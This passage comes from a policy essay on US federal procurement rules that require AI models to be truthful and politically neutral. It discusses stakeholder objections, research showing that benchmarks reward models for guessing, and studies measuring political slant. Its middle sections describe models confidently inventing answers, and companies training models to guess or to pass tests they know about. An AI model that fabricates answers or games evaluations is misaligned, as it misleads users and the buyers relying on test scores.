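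Smaller software firms worried about secret tests. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT objects that the June draft would let the government withhold its testing methods until it was already moving to end a contract, so a company might fail a standard it had never seen. ACT concedes that companies might train their models to pass a published test. Examination boards have the same problem, and they publish the syllabus and marking scheme but keep the questions secret. ACT similarly asks for a fixed, general description of the tests when the parties sign the contract. The draft also forbade contractors to introduce ideology through their choice of training data, and ACT points out that every developer has to choose some data and leave out the rest.

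Civil-liberties groups were more worried about who would judge compliance. A coalition that includes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) warned that undefined standards of neutrality would let the government decide at its own discretion which models complied, and so pressure developers to suit the politics of the day. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly said of the final clause that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the final clause left less room for political misuse than the drafts, but that an official could still use it to try to coerce a vendor.

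Any buyer has to judge what it buys, and an agency can test whether a model gets treaty dates right without dictating the dates. This answers the critics on that point but not on neutrality, because the order classes certain ideas as ideological before anyone has checked them. Its account of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and claims about these are partly factual. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that made-up résumés sent to American employers got about 50 per cent more calls back under white-sounding names than under black-sounding ones. A model that describes this study correctly meets the first principle, truth-seeking, but an official who dislikes the subject might say it had broken the second, neutrality. The law firm Baker Botts saw a similar tension in GSA's March draft, which gave no standard for telling ideological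 content from a legitimate safety measure.

### Tests that reward guessing

Even officials with no political aims would find it hard to test AI for truthfulness, because most common tests reward the wrong behaviour. Adam Kalai and three colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explained why in a 2025 paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A hallucination here is a plausible but false statement.

Kalai and his colleagues point out that a model can learn spelling from patterns in its training text but can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear there only once.

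The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model that gives that answer scores no better than one that makes something up. Kalai and his colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want high scores on these tests will train their models to guess.

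Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of an answer. If mistakes cost nothing, it expects to score 0.6 by answering and 0 by declining, so it should answer. It should answer even if it is only 1 per cent sure. But if a wrong answer costs 3 points, its expected score from answering is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

and it should decline. More generally, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer a question on which mistakes cost *c* points only if

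p > c/(1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50 per cent. The threshold rises to 75 per cent for a 3-point penalty and 90 per cent for a 9-point penalty. Kalai and his colleagues propose that tests state the penalty in the question, so that the model can apply the right threshold. Unlike the Brier score, this doesn't require the model to report its exact confidence, only to judge whether it is above the threshold.

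OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns show how those results score under different penalties.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, mistakes free | Score, mistakes cost 1 | Score, mistakes cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

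An agency that compared only the number of right answers would buy o4-mini, which gives almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Penalizing wrong answers corrects this, but a model that declined every question would then score 0 and beat both, so a sensible buyer would also require a minimum share of right answers.

More recent models have the same difficulty. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, got just over half the questions right on the Artificial Analysis test, on which Grok 4 had given nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. That was a record at the time, but on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer 88 per cent of the time instead of declining to answer. A few months later, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reduced that share to about 50 per cent while answering about as many questions correctly, so developers can make a model decline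 more often when it would otherwise give a wrong answer.

The text of the rule doesn't quite cover this problem. It requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information" is incomplete or contradictory, which depends on the available evidence rather than on what the model has learned. Somebody's birthday may be well documented even if the model never learned it. If the model invents a date, it breaks the requirement to be truthful but not the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty, because the evidence has no gap. An agency that wants models to indicate when they lack information should put that in the contract.

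It would also have to choose the penalty for a wrong answer. Vought's memorandum lets agencies ask for scores on honesty, and on accuracy with both ambiguous and straightforward questions, but it sets no penalty or pass mark, and the idea of truth doesn't supply them either. If a veteran asks whether he qualifies for a pension, a wrong "no" could cost him thousands of dollars, so the model should answer only when its answer is nearly certain to be right. A clerk who wants to know which of three old files probably contains a letter can use a guess, because she will check the files anyway. Somebody other than the vendor should run the test. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

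### Measuring slant

These tests work only for questions with answers that somebody can check, such as whether unemployment rose last year. Whether the minimum wage is too low depends partly on what people value, so no answer can be marked correct. Many political questions fall in between. For example, whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a question of fact, but economists disagree about it. A truthful model would report the main findings and the disagreement. A panel of economists could grade that answer, though less reliably than someone could check a simple fact like a date.

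In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tried to measure political slant in AI models by asking about 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left, and on many questions Democrats and Republicans agreed about this. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. The study is good evidence of how the answers come across, but an answer can sound left-wing or right-wing and still be correct.

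Vought also suggests comparing answers to pairs of requests from opposite political sides. Anthropic did this in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs. By its count, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of them, Grok 4 in 96, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. One of Anthropic's models did the grading, so another grader might give different figures.

A model can be even-handed and still inaccurate. If one user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another asks for an essay arguing that they don't, a model that helps both equally is even-handed but misleads the first user. A truthful model has to treat the two requests differently. Testing for even-handedness makes sense only on questions where the evidence leaves room for both sides, and somebody has to decide which questions those are.

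Training a model to be truthful may make it less neutral. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT trained models to score true statements above false ones, using everyday and scientific facts that were not meant to be political. The models then tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. The effect was strong on climate and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. It isn't clear whether this happened because the collections of facts had a hidden slant, because the models responded to the style of the statements, or for some other reason. A company that found this lean in its own model would have to decide whether to train it away, which might make the model less accurate. The order doesn't specify whether truth-seeking or neutrality should take priority.

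### What the rule values

The order calls for reliable AI because Americans will use it to learn skills, find information and get through their daily lives, and nothing in the order treats truth as good for its own sake. The order also balances truth against other concerns by allowing for technical limitations and companies' secrets. It applies to the output officials get from AI but not to what they believe or say, so an agency could get the correct unemployment figure from a compliant model and publish a false one without breaking the rule.

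The truth-seeking principle is reasonable and mainly protects users. People who rely on a model for information about pensions or safety regulations benefit from true answers whatever their politics, and requiring the model's answers to indicate uncertainty helps them decide when to check.

The neutrality principle, as the order states it, is a political standard. The order names only one political side's ideas as dogma, and it calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. He also encouraged all American companies to reject it, so he hoped to influence more than the government's own software. A president from the other party could replace "DEI" with an idea she disliked, keep the rest of the wording, and give vendors the opposite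 instructions.

Officials have since removed some of the politics from the rule. Vought dropped the reference to DEI, and GSA dropped most of the neutrality principle. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, told Will that the principle was unworkable "both technically and contractually". GSA's clause is now closer to a safeguard than the order was, although its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" would still let an official punish a company for a true answer she disliked. The Pentagon's templates leave more room for such punishment because they enforce both principles. The Pentagon would be protecting users if it sent a company a notice because its model invented a regulation, but it would be enforcing a political standard if it did so because the model correctly described the résumé study.
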